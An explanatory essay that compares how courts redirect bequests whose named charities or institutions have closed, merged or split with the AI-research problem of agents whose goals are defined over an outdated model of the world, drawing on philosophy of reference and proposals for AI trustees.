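# Carrying out a dead person's instructions when their terms no longer refer to anything

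## What a dead person's instructions depend on

A will is a set of instructions that other people carry out after its author has died. It refers to the institutions, property and relatives that exist when the author writes it, and decades can pass before anyone acts on it. By then, a hospital it names may have merged with another or a company may have broken up, so the instruction refers to something that no longer exists. Courts have dealt with such cases for centuries. Researchers who study artificial agents have a similar problem when they ask what happens to an agent's goal after the agent replaces the model of the world used to define it.

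In a typical case from British Columbia, a Ms McGregor left most of her estate in trust for the lifetime of her disabled son, who was living at an institution called Woodlands when she made her will. When he died, the money was to go to the Auxiliary for Woodlands, a charity that arranged extra activities for the residents. Knowledge Bureau's *Structure Your Estate For All Instances Or Courts Will* (2014) reports that the Auxiliary had stopped operating by the time he died in 2013, leaving the executor with $250,000 intended for it.

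McGregor's will was in order, and the executor, a trust company, was ready to pay. But nobody could ask her what she wanted, and the words "Auxiliary for Woodlands" no longer picked anything out. In this report, the *principal* is the person whose wishes count, and the *delegate* is whoever carries them out, such as an executor, a trustee or, some day, an AI system. A term *refers* when it picks out something in the world. The problem arises when the principal is dead, the instruction is intact, the delegate is willing, and a term in the instruction either refers to nothing or has several present-day claimants and no rule for choosing among them.

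People can usually ask a living person what an instruction meant, but after the person dies they must infer it, and they can disagree. Margaret Gurney of Oneonta, New York, set up a trust in 2007 that would give a fifth of its remaining assets to St. Mary's Roman Catholic School. The school closed in 2011 and she died in 2015. According to her trustee, she had lost the capacity to revise the gift by the time anyone knew of the closure. In *Matter of Gurney* (2017), the judges of the New York Appellate Division disagreed about what she had intended, and neither side could cite a sentence in which she had considered the question. Four judges held that she had meant only that school, because every institution she gave to was in Oneonta, she had written out the school's street address, and the document did not mention her faith. The fifth inferred a broader charitable wish, because most of her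 estate went to charity, she had set no condition about the school staying open, and she had long supported both the school and the parish that ran it. Under the majority's decision, the money went to a college and a hospital.

### Troubles of a different kind

A dead person's instructions can fail even when every term in them still refers to something, because the person asked to carry them out may refuse. Franz Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod refused, though both men knew which manuscripts Kafka meant.

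An instruction can also be clear but impossible to follow. Jeanette Sarkisian Wagner, who died in 2022, left a quarter of her residuary estate to fund scholarships at Harvard's business school for students of Armenian heritage with a focus on ethics or social enterprise. The school and people of Armenian heritage both existed, but Harvard said that it could not select scholars by ethnicity and that its degrees had no concentration in either subject. In *Matter of Estate of Wagner* (2025), the New York County Surrogate's Court found literal compliance impracticable and sent the money to the American University of Armenia. The court did not rule on whether a scholarship restricted by ancestry would have been unlawful. A direction to keep a family's money in a trade that the legislature later bans would be a plainer example of illegality, because its meaning is clear but the law forbids carrying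 it out.

An instruction may also be clear, lawful and feasible but now look wasteful. Beryl Buck left a fortune for the needy of one Californian county. According to Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, the fund's value soared after her death and its trustees wanted to spend some of it in other counties, although nobody doubted which county she meant.

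In each of these cases the delegate can say exactly what obeying would involve and what prevents it or counts against it. When a term no longer refers to anything, no one can say what obeying would involve. A trustee who pays Gurney's share to the parish and a trustee who pays it to the hospital can both claim to be obeying her. Spending Buck's money outside her county overrides a wish that can be stated, so it needs a justification for overriding the dead, whereas the dispute with McGregor is about what the wish was.

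Courts separate these problems less neatly. The New York statute at issue in both Gurney's and Wagner's cases covers charitable gifts whose terms have become "impracticable or impossible", whatever the cause. Real cases also mix the causes. One dispute was mainly about impossibility, but it also involved a small failure of reference, because "a focus on ethics" matched nothing in Harvard's list of degrees.

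A related problem arises when a will simply misnames its beneficiaries. Michael Flynn's will of 2019 left money to four bodies, including an "FBI Widows and Orphans Fund", but none of them existed under the names he gave. In *Matter of Flynn* (2026), the New York County Surrogate's Court approved the closest organisations his executors could find. Flynn could have corrected the names on the day he signed, which distinguishes his case from McGregor's, where there was nothing to correct.

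### Wills, trusts and time

One English will illustrates most of the few legal terms needed for the later cases. Candia Midworth, who bred llamas in Surrey, signed her will in 1994 and died in 2022. Lawyers call her the *testator*, a principal whose instructions are in a will. An *executor* is the person a testator appoints to collect the property, pay the debts and distribute what is left. Midworth appointed her solicitors' firm or its successor, but the successor had dissolved before she died. One of the charities in the will, British Camelids Limited, therefore obtained authority to administer the estate and brought the High Court of Justice case *British Camelids Limited v Brooke Hospital for Animals & Ors* (2025).

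Midworth left her llamas and her llama pictures to friends. What remains of an estate after debts and gifts of that sort is the *residue*, which is often the bulk of it. Her whole estate was worth about £1.9 million net. Most of the residue was to go to a friend, Peter Grossman, if he outlived her. He died in 2013, so a substitute clause divided the residue among whichever of six named animal organisations existed at her death.

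Many wills have no such substitute. A failed gift of a particular sum or object then usually falls into the residue. If a share of the residue itself fails, the other residuary recipients may take it, as they did in Gurney's case. If nobody remains, the property passes by *intestacy*, which means it goes to relatives in the order the law sets for people who leave no valid instructions. McGregor's gift would have gone to her next of kin, but the only one her executor knew of was a woman in East Sussex who never answered its letter. Disinherited's *Bequest to Non Existent Charity Saved By Cy-Pres Doctrine* reproduces a passage of the judgment that gives the alternatives for a gift to a vanished institution as intestacy or *cy-près*, the court's power to redirect a failed charitable gift to a purpose close to the original. The judge chose cy-près, and the money went to the organisation that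 was caring for McGregor's son when he died.

An executor's work normally ends once the estate is distributed, but a *trust* can last much longer. A person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it for someone else's benefit or for a purpose. The rule against perpetuities has limited how long most private trusts can last. Under the common-law form of the rule, an interest in property is void unless it is certain to settle on its owner, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created. In practice that allows about a century. Judges feared that without the rule the dead would control property for ever. Many American states have since relaxed or abolished it.

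A trust for a charitable purpose can last indefinitely. The usual justification is that it benefits the public, and that a purpose such as relieving sickness will not run out of people to help, whereas a family line can die out. Charitable trusts also have a public enforcer, a law officer of the state. According to Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, the classical demand that every trust have identifiable beneficiaries served to ensure that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustee. For charities, the law officer does this. The Attorney General was a party to Midworth's case to represent a wildlife sanctuary that had ceased to exist. A court can also redirect a charitable gift whose object has gone, so a permanent trust need not stay tied to its original object.

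Crawford points out that the law now also permits trusts for pets, for cryopreserved remains and, most likely, for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions. She proposes time limits and closer oversight for all of them. The number of very long-lived instructions is therefore growing, and some of the new ones lack the supervision that made permanent charities tolerable.

### Goals and the models behind them

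Anything that plans needs a model of the world. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model contains. A street map's ontology consists of roads and junctions, so the map can't be used to answer questions about soil. A *utility function* is a rule that gives a number to every state the model can represent, with higher numbers for states the agent should prefer. If S is the set of states, the function can be written U: S → ℝ, meaning that it takes only members of S and returns a real number for each.

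Suppose the agent now adopts a better model, whose states form a different set, S′. For a state s′ in the new set, U(s′) is undefined, just as a price list for fruit gives no price for a train ticket. To use the old goal again, the agent needs a translation t from the new states to the old ones, so that it can compute U(t(s′)). The old goal does not determine which translation is right, because its author did not have S′ in mind. An entry on LessWrong, a forum for writing on AI and rationality, calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. It gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives based on that faith no longer make sense.

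We can put McGregor's will in these terms by letting U be the number of dollars that reach the Auxiliary for Woodlands. An accurate model of British Columbia's charities in 2013 has no entry for the Auxiliary. A program that treated the missing entry as zero would give every use of the money the same score, whether it was helping disabled people or burning the cash, while one that treated it as an error would stop. McGregor would presumably have disliked both outcomes.

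The parallel has a limit. In her case the world changed, but everyone still knew what the Auxiliary had been, so a court could study its activities and look for something similar. In the believer's case only the believer's account of the world changed, and on the new account there was never anything to study. A will is also written in prose for human readers, who share the testator's background and can take their doubts to a judge. An AI delegate would fall somewhere between the two cases, because it would work from prose but act through its own model of the world, which its makers might replace many times.

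### An AI delegate that outlives its principal

Such a delegate would be a software agent with standing instructions from someone now dead, authority over money or accounts, and the ability to act without fresh approval. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) contains the fullest design, though it is a work of speculative design rather than a product plan. A living person drafts an "agentic will" in interviews with an AI. Once others have verified the death, the will can no longer be changed and an agent takes control of the funds. The agent then repeatedly reads the will, interprets its duties, checks the state of the world, plans, acts and records what it did. It may spend no more than its endowment earns, so the money need not run out. It may move to newer AI models but remains bound by the same will. Only a procedure that the person accepted in advance can end it.

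Murphy, an American estate lawyer, describes a more conventional version that he worked out with his colleague David Hirsch. A program trained on the settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions would act as trustee or advise the trustees. Instead of guessing what Beryl Buck would have wanted, her trustees could ask the program. They would have far more evidence than a will provides, and a record of Gurney's views on Catholic schooling might have kept five judges from disagreeing. But the evidence would still end at the settlor's death, and any answer about circumstances the settlor never considered would be the program's extrapolation. Some courts might also refuse to consider such evidence. The High Court of Justice remarked that evidence of Midworth's subjective intentions would have been inadmissible, although the New York majority relied on testimony about Gurney's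 private attitudes.

As of December 2026 there is no publicly known case of an AI system serving as a dead person's executor, trustee or other standing delegate. Hu and Long's working website only drafts and simulates wills; they have activated none and built no agent for anyone who has died. Annino (2026), in *The Fifth Inheritance*, treats an AI that passes on a dead founder's judgment as a prospect for family businesses to consider. The nearest thing in use is a persona that advises living users in the name of a dead expert, the Chinese adviser Zhang Xuefeng, but it has no instructions from him to carry out. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026), a study of online discussions about the persona, found that people demanded up-to-date knowledge and families checked the advice. It also notes that whatever the living add to the persona changes what Zhang appears to recommend.

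The law is one obstacle. Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026) states that an AI cannot be an estate trustee in Ontario, where the role requires someone who can swear affidavits and bear liability. Brown's *AI and trusteeship* reaches the same conclusion for England, where trustees may delegate some functions, but only to legal persons. Software can therefore do clerical work but cannot hold a trustee's discretion. Brown is responding to writers such as Anselmo Reyes, who thinks an AI could be an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it. Brown's argument from legal personality is his strongest because it does not depend on how capable the software becomes. But the requirement is easy to work around. Murphy suggests appointing a company as trustee and binding its human manager to follow the AI's directions. An agent that simply held cryptocurrency and paid for its own computing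 would not need any legal office, and Hu and Long note that agents can already do both.

### Why the length of service matters

The longer a delegate serves, the more terms in its instructions will stop referring to anything. An article in The Philanthropist, a Canadian journal, describes a woman who left part of the residue of her estate for a tuberculosis sanatorium at Tranquille, British Columbia, after the death of someone who was to benefit from the estate first. The sanatorium was open when she died in 1944, so an immediate gift would have raised no question. But it closed in 1958, and the gift fell due in 1970.

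Midworth died 28 years after making her will. By then, two of the six organisations in her substitute clause were still the same legal entities, three had passed their work to newly formed companies, and the sanctuary no longer existed.

Suppose that each thing an instruction names has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing or changing form in any year, independently of the others. A single term then has about a 75 per cent chance of lasting 28 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If an instruction depends on six such terms, the chance that all of them last a century is about one in 400. Actual rates will vary, but at any constant rate above zero, a delegate that serves indefinitely is certain to meet the problem eventually. The wishes that Hu and Long collected seem more fragile than most. One participant wanted an agent to maintain their social media photographs for ever, "the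 way I keep them now", but social media feeds have existed for only a few decades.

Evidence of what the words meant is also lost over time. Gurney's trustee had known her and could testify about her fond memories of volunteering at the school. In Midworth's case, nobody could produce a document from the time showing how one of the campaigns she named had operated in 1994. A delegate in its second century would have no witnesses and might already have made several substitutions. If it had moved McGregor's money from the Auxiliary to her son's last home, and that home then closed, the delegate could look for a recipient similar to the home or go back to the will and look for one similar to the Auxiliary, and it could find a different recipient in each case.

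## How a term stops referring

A term stops referring through *extinction* when nothing remains for it to refer to, as when the Auxiliary for Woodlands closed and left no successor. A term can also stop referring when many things remain that it could refer to.

In a *merger*, several things become one. Suppose a testator leaves £10,000 to St Luke's Hospital and £5,000 to the Royal Infirmary because she thinks St Luke's does better work, and the two then combine. The executor can pay the combined hospital but can no longer favour St Luke's. In a *split*, one thing becomes several, as when a will gives a niece "my shares in the Northern Railway" and the company divides into three before the testator dies. In a *boundary shift*, the tests that people used to recognise a kind of thing give conflicting results for new cases. A man who left "my photographs" to a friend in 1970 meant prints in albums.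 A picture on his phone also came from a camera and shows the same family, but it isn't a physical object the friend can take home.

A *candidate* is a present-day thing that the old term could plausibly refer to. Extinction leaves no candidates, a split leaves several, and a merger leaves one that includes more than the principal named. A boundary shift usually doesn't affect the term's central cases, so nobody would dispute that it covers the albums, and only the newer cases are in doubt.

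Some terms never referred to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston, and nineteenth-century physicists that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether. Neither exists. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, uses both as examples of terms that failed to refer even though scientists made good predictions with the theories containing them. If a physicist had left money for ether research in 1880, his gift would have had no object from the day he signed, unlike McGregor's, whose object disappeared later.

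### Descriptions and chains of use

A delegate deciding whether a term still refers needs a view of what made it refer before. One view is that a speaker has a description in mind, such as "the city where the Sava meets the Danube", and the name refers to whatever fits it. Philosophers usually credit this view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who wrote around 1900. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued instead that someone first attaches the word to a thing, for instance by naming it in its presence. Others then pick up the word and intend to use it as the people they learned it from did. A later use refers to the thing at the start of that chain, even if the speaker has false beliefs about it.

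The main argument for chains is that people can refer to things they describe badly or can't describe at all. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, points out that he can talk about weasels without being able to tell a weasel from a stoat. Someone who thought tigers were spotted, plant-eating dogs could still be talking about tigers.

Putnam (1973) gave a different argument against the description account. He imagined a distant planet where people use the word "water" for a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. He argued that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even though speakers in both places would describe their liquid the same way. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, objects that chemistry rules out a substance so similar to water. Charities are easier to duplicate, and two children's hospitals could well match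 every description a donor would think to give.

The accounts disagree when an institution changes its form. For example, a woman leaves money in 1980 to Mill Street Hospital, which she would have described as the hospital in Mill Street that treats poor children. Later the charity that runs it changes its name to Northgate and moves across town. The chain still leads to the charity, but her description no longer fits it. If somebody opened a free children's clinic in the empty building, the description would fit the clinic.

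If the charity instead dissolves and a new company takes over the building, nurses, patients and name, the new company fits her description perfectly, but the chain leads back to a legal body that no longer exists. If the charity survives but sells the hospital and lives on the rent from its other properties, the chain leads to a charity that is now a landlord.

Few people would want her money to go to the landlord, or to a clinic she had never heard of, so neither account is safe to follow on its own. Both face the same problems in the philosophy of science. According to Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, description theories cannot explain how scientists go on referring to the same thing after their theories change, while causal theories make reference so easy that they cannot explain why it ever fails. Long descriptions make the first problem worse.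 In *Reference* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Michael Devitt considers the view that each term in a theory gets its reference from its links with all the others. On that view, if a theory is false, none of its terms refer to anything. Similarly, a testator whose idea of the hospital included its matron and number of beds would lose her beneficiary when the matron was replaced.

Tracing a name back through a chain of speakers to its first use doesn't always settle what was named. Someone who points at a tiger to name it is also pointing at a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate, so Kitcher argues that the namer must have had some kind of similarity in mind. The name "Mill Street Hospital" likewise applied to a registered charity, a building, a staff and a service to sick children. In 1980 these were all in one place, and nobody had to say which one the name referred to.

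Kitcher proposes choosing the referent that best explains why the speaker said what she did. In his account, a scientist might mean a natural kind and offer a description as his best guess about it, to be dropped if it proves wrong. Or he might mean whatever fits the description, and keep the description even if the things that fit it turn out to have little in common. Testators vary in the same way. A woman who copied the hospital's name and charity number from a leaflet presumably meant that body, whatever she believed about it. If she had written "whichever hospital in Mill Street treats poor children", she would have meant any hospital that fit the description. Most wills give only a name, so the delegate has to infer the intention from other evidence, as the judges in Gurney's case tried to do.

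For Norton, whether reference works through descriptions or chains matters less than how similar the possible referents are. Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in ways that cannot all be true, yet they refer to the same city because no other city comes close to fitting. He compares this to weighing a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each. A reading of 51 grams still means ten coins, since the number of coins must be whole. But if someone marks out a new state on empty land by drawing a line on a map, a wobble in the line might be a slip of the pen or a grant of territory, because the possible borders are so close together. An executor can usually identify a misnamed charity easily, because few organisations have names or work close to what the testator wrote, but after an organisation splits there is always more than one close match.

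### Newton's "mass"

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that a term can refer partly to each of two things without referring fully to either. His example was Newton's word "mass". Ryan's *Feyerabend and incommensurability* (2002) sets out the argument in detail.

Where Newton had one quantity, the theory of relativity has two. *Rest mass*, which Field called proper mass, does not depend on how fast a body moves. *Relativistic mass* grows with speed. If m₀ is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, the relativistic mass m is given by a formula that Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, includes among the modern descriptions of mass:

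m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At everyday speeds, a body's rest mass and relativistic mass are almost exactly equal. At 0.6 of the speed of light, v²/c² is 0.36 and the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1/0.8, or 1.25, kilograms.

Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Its momentum, in units of kilograms times the speed of light, is 0.75. Relativistic mass gives the right figure, 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, while rest mass gives 0.6. But Newton also held that a body keeps the same mass however fast it moves, which is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass. Because each quantity makes only one of these claims true, Field concluded that there is no fact about which one Newton meant, and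 that his word "mass" *partially denoted* both.

This differs from ordinary ambiguity. A modern physicist who uses "mass" in both senses means one or the other each time and can say which, but Newton could not have said which he meant, because nobody had yet drawn the distinction.

Field's rule explains why much of what Newton said using the word "mass" was still true. A sentence is true only if it is true on every candidate, and false only if it is false on every candidate. If it is true on one and false on another, it has no determinate truth value. When someone puts an object on a pan balance and reports a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, the report is true on both candidates. Newton's sentences about momentum and constant mass each have no determinate truth value, but a sentence joining them with "and" is false, because no single quantity satisfies both.

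Field used a more everyday example in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. People before Newton said "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. A 10-kilogram piece of iron on the moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram piece on Earth but weighs less, about 16 newtons against 49, and nothing in the older usage settles which is heavier. If both pieces are on Earth, the larger one is heavier in either sense, so it is true to call it heavier. Newton exposed this indeterminacy by separating mass from weight, and Einstein then exposed another in "mass" itself. Field allows that present-day terms may contain further indeterminacies that nobody can yet see.

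John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton referred to rest mass. According to Ryan, they also denied that "mass" is ambiguous in modern physics, though they accepted that partial reference was conceivable. On their view, Newton was right that mass is constant and wrong about momentum at high speeds. Many physicists now reserve "mass" for rest mass, which gives this view some support. But that convention was adopted after relativity, so it is weak evidence of what Newton had in mind in 1687.

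Kitcher replied in 1978 that different uses of one word can have different referents. Ryan retells Kitcher's story of Eustacia Evergreen, a millionairess who hires an impostor to live under her name among unsuspecting neighbours. A neighbour who promises to introduce a friend to the famous Eustacia Evergreen refers to the millionairess. When the neighbour says that Eustacia invited him to her next party, he refers to the impostor. Each use has one referent, even if we can't always tell which. Kitcher treated the old chemical phrase "dephlogisticated air" the same way, holding that some uses referred to oxygen and others to nothing. He wrote that he had found no convincing historical case that required partial reference, but he and Stanford produced one in 2000.

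For a will, Kitcher's approach is the better place to start, because a will has one author and evidence about her circumstances often shows which candidate she meant. One weakness of this approach is that we choose with hindsight which beliefs fixed the reference, and the speakers themselves did not choose them. Thorsteinsson (2017) calls this the retrospection problem in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*. An executor could easily pick whichever of the testator's beliefs about Mill Street leads to the recipient he prefers. And if nobody could tell the candidates apart when she wrote the will, she may not have intended one over the other, in which case Field's account describes her position better than Kitcher's.

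Ryan also endorses David Papineau's objection to the rule itself. Field tested Newton's sentences against today's two quantities, but he also held that many of today's terms are probably indeterminate. If rest mass turns out to be two things, a sentence that is true on both of today's candidates might be false on one of the new ones. In his later paper *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), Papineau argues that imprecise definitions usually do no harm, because they usually leave no doubt about the referent. That is reassuring about most words in most wills, but it doesn't remove the objection to Field, because his rule works only relative to a list of candidates, and a delegate that serves for centuries may have to lengthen the list.

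### A bequest for Czechoslovakia

Field's rule is about the truth of sentences, but we can adapt it to instructions. An act is safe if it complies with the instruction under every candidate referent of the term, and it is plainly a breach if it complies under none of them.

A hypothetical will, signed in 1985, leaves £60,000 "to buy books for public libraries in Czechoslovakia, no part of it to be spent outside that country". The money becomes available in 1994, a year after the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia. "Czechoslovakia" could now be taken to mean either successor state or, arguably, the old territory, which now consists of both countries.

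| What the delegate does | If the term means the Czech Republic | If it means Slovakia | If it means the old territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests the money briefly and asks libraries in both countries what they need | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Buys books for a library in Vienna | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Spends everything in Brno, a Czech city | Complies | Breach | Complies |
| Spends everything in Košice, a Slovak city | Breach | Complies | Complies |
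| Spends half in each country | Breach | Breach | Complies |

The delegate can prepare, and can turn Vienna down, without deciding what the term refers to. But the will directs it to buy books, so it must decide by the time it has to pay for them.

The bottom row is surprising because, if the successor states are the only candidates, dividing the money is a breach on both readings. On each reading, half the money goes abroad. The same thing happened when we joined Newton's two sentences. Most people would still think that dividing the money came closest to what the testator wanted, which is a good reason to include the old territory in the list of candidates. The rule then classes both dividing the money and spending it all in Brno as disputed, and gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, the delegate needs evidence about the testator. If she had grown up in Košice and written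 fondly about its library, Slovakia would have a strong claim, but if she had only admired Czechoslovakia from a distance, it would be hard to justify leaving out either half.

Other words in the instruction also affect how much harm the breakup of Czechoslovakia does. With the ban on spending abroad, a delegate that divided the money between the two countries would break an express condition on either narrow reading. Without the ban, it would do half of what the testator asked. A direction to give books to every public library in Czechoslovakia would have caused much less difficulty, because a delegate with enough money could have supplied every library in both countries. That would have satisfied the direction whether "Czechoslovakia" meant the Czech Republic, Slovakia or the old territory.

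### When features come apart

A boundary shift can happen without any institution dividing or closing. In his 1945 essay *Verifiability*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most words for things in the world have an *open texture*, meaning that people define them for the cases they expect, and no definition covers every case that could arise. For example, the existing use of "cat" doesn't settle whether the word applies to an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Nor does the existing use of "gold" settle whether it applies to a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, because nobody had needed to decide such cases.

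Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because people hesitate over whether to apply it to men of medium height, and a rule such as "over 185 centimetres" would end the hesitation. "Gold" may have no borderline cases at present, but it has open texture because cases could arise that nobody has imagined. A more careful definition can settle only the cases its author thinks of. A solicitor can therefore remove the vagueness from a will but can only reduce its open texture.

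*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer on a similar idea in AI research, argues that nearly all human concepts refer to collections of features that occur together. *Model splintering* happens when conditions change so much that the features separate and the old concept no longer applies well. For example, according to the primer, people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. A stopped heart was easy to check, and it occurred together with the other features of death, including permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart without killing the patient. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. People redefined death as the death of the brain, and Franklin and colleagues expect that the definition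 would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

The same thing can happen to a machine-learning system within its training data. Franklin and colleagues cite a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Drains and collapsed lungs appeared together in the training images, so the program scored well, but it would have been no use for patients who had not yet been treated.

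In all these cases, a delegate can't tell which feature matters from how people used the word before the features separated. Every death certificate from 1850 is consistent with both "the heart has stopped" and "the person will never wake", just as every weight Newton took is consistent with both kinds of mass. The delegate also needs evidence about why people cared whether the word applied. For example, a widow's pension begins at death because her husband will not earn again, which supports defining death by permanence rather than heartbeat.

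Franklin and colleagues' remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They recommend continual retraining and wider testing to achieve it. But their primer gives no way to measure how much meaning an extension preserves, which is the point in dispute when a concept's features separate. They also make an exception for concepts that people can fully express in mathematics. The exception must be narrow, because Newton's exact equations did not protect the concept of "mass". Fleisner notes that physicists already had several conceptions of mass before relativity, including a body's resistance to being pushed and the pull of gravity on it. Experiments show that these have the same numerical value, but their definitions don't require it.

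### A changed world or a corrected model

A term can fail because of a *changed world* or a *corrected model*. "Czechoslovakia" failed because the world changed. It referred to one state until 1993, when that state split into two. "Mass" failed because physicists corrected their model. Moving bodies already had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass in Newton's day, but physicists' account of them changed when Einstein published his theory. When a term fails because of a corrected model, the principal was wrong, or knew too little, from the start.

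Most of the failures described so far can result either from a change in the world or from a discovery about it. Hospitals merge when their boards sign an agreement, but the morning star and the evening star became one when Greek astronomers, who had named them separately, realised that both were the planet Venus. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) uses this example to show how concepts combine as inquiry advances. A Greek who left one sum for the study of each star would have left two gifts for the same planet, though nothing in the sky had changed. Terms can also turn out to refer to nothing in either way, as when the Auxiliary for Woodlands disappeared or when people discovered that the ether had never existed.

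When the world has changed, the principal's reasons may still be sound, and a delegate can look for something similar to what has gone, as a court could with the Auxiliary. When a mistaken belief has been corrected, the instruction may never have worked, and at least one of the principal's reasons rested on the mistake. The delegate then has to decide which of the principal's other beliefs to keep, and whether any wish is left without the mistaken one. For example, two men might each have left money for ether research in 1880, one because he wanted to know how light travels and the other because he thought the spirits of the dead lived in the ether. The first would probably have accepted research on electromagnetic fields, but it is much less clear that the second would have wanted to fund any physics. Both men could have written the same words, so a delegate that read only the wills would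 treat them alike.

Some cases are hard to classify. Pluto stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers had found similar bodies and redefined the category. Its orbit had not changed, and astronomers had not been wrong to think it existed. A 1990 gift for "research on the planets" needs no repair if the delegate reads "planets" as people used the word then.

Death is harder to classify. If the word once meant that the heart had stopped, surgery changed the circumstances in which the word is used. If people always meant the permanent end of a life and took a stopped heart as a sure sign of it, surgery showed that the sign was unreliable. For most of history, a legacy due "when my brother dies" and one due "when my brother's heart stops" would have been paid on the same day. If the brother's heart has been stopped for a transplant, a delegate can wait under the first wording but would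 have to pay at once under the second.

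## Gifts to institutions that closed, merged or were reconstituted

When an institution such as a hospital closes or changes hands, a court has to decide whether a testator's money was for the charity, the building, the staff or the service to patients. English judges usually choose the service. Unless the charity was a company, they treat a gift to it as a gift for its work, and they send the money to whoever does that work now. This is called a *purpose gift*, and it can take effect even after the named institution has closed.

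### The English test

Marjorie Thompson of Sunderland died in 2020 and left her residue in equal shares to fifteen organisations. Seven entries were so unclear that the administrator of her estate went to court. She had signed the will in 2016, but according to Mulcock, a commentator on the case, the list probably came from a will she made in the 1970s. The tax website Ross Martin reports that the court found a recipient for all seven. To identify them, Davis-White (2024), in *William John Dryden v Lorna Young & Ors*, gathered the earlier decisions into a single test with five steps. The High Court of Justice summarised the test the following year and applied it to Candia Midworth's will.

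1. The judge identifies the body that the testator named, as things stood when she made the will. One of Thompson's gifts was to a "Society for the Preservation of English Countryside". Two national charities, a company and a trust, had names something like that. Davis-White chose the company because it was active in 2016, when the trust was only a shell.
2. The judge finds out whether that body was a company. If so, the starting point is that the testator gave the money to the company itself. If not, the starting point is a purpose gift.
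3. The judge looks for anything in the will that points the other way. A testator may have wanted to give only if one particular body survived to handle the money, or may have wanted a company to hold the money for one particular purpose.
4. The judge looks at what has happened since. A purpose gift goes to the body that now carries on the work, and if there is none, the court can apply the money cy-près. A company takes its gift unless it has formally dissolved, even if it is insolvent or has changed its objects.
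5. If the gift has failed, the judge looks for a *general charitable intention*, which means a wish to benefit a kind of work and not only the one named recipient or method. If there was one, the court redirects the money cy-près. Otherwise the money goes wherever the will sends failed gifts, or to relatives by intestacy.

Davis-White held that, at the third step, a judge should search the will for a reason to make the gift depend on the institution's survival, not for a reason to free it from that condition. Most wills give only the institution's name, so under this approach most gifts to unincorporated charities are treated as purpose gifts.

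The effect of a hospital's closure on a gift therefore depends on whether the hospital was incorporated. If it was unincorporated and another hospital has taken over its patients, the gift has not failed, whether or not the testator had a wider charitable intention. If a company ran the hospital and has since been dissolved, the money reaches the patients only if the testator had such an intention.

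### Why companies are different

An unincorporated charity is a group of trustees or committee members who hold property under a set of rules. It is not a legal person, so it can't own anything. The members can't take a legacy for themselves either, so the gift can only take effect as money held for the charity's purpose. Mr Justice Buckley reasoned this way in *Re Vernon*, decided in 1962, and the Singapore High Court's *DFS v NUHS Fund Limited* (2023) quotes him at length in its review of the English cases. A company is a legal person that can own and spend money, so a gift to it can take effect without a purpose attached. Buckley held that a donor's motive of helping the company's work does not create a trust.

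In *Re Finger*, about a decade later, a woman had left her residue to eleven charitable bodies, two of which no longer existed when she died. The National Radium Commission had been unincorporated, and the National Council for Maternity and Child Welfare had been a company. Her will only named them. Mr Justice Goff held that the first gift survived as a gift for the Commission's work. He held that the second had failed, but he found a general charitable intention, so the money could still go to charity. Goff admitted that treating unincorporated bodies and companies differently would produce "anomalous results", but he thought the distinction too well established to abandon.

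A gift to a dissolved company can fail even when a similar body has received the company's assets. A man who died in 1966 left the residue of his estate to the Rationalist Endowment Fund Ltd and asked it to set up a hostel for rationalists who had fallen on hard times. The company had dissolved itself the year before his death and passed its assets to the Rationalist Press Association, a similar body. The judge found no general charitable intention, and the gift failed.

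*Re Vernon* is an awkward authority for the distinction because Buckley upheld a gift to a company that no longer existed. He held that the charity was distinct from the company that ran it and could not cease to exist while its assets and activities continued. *The Construction of Charitable Gifts*, an article that compares these decisions, objects that if this is right, it is hard to see what difference incorporation makes.

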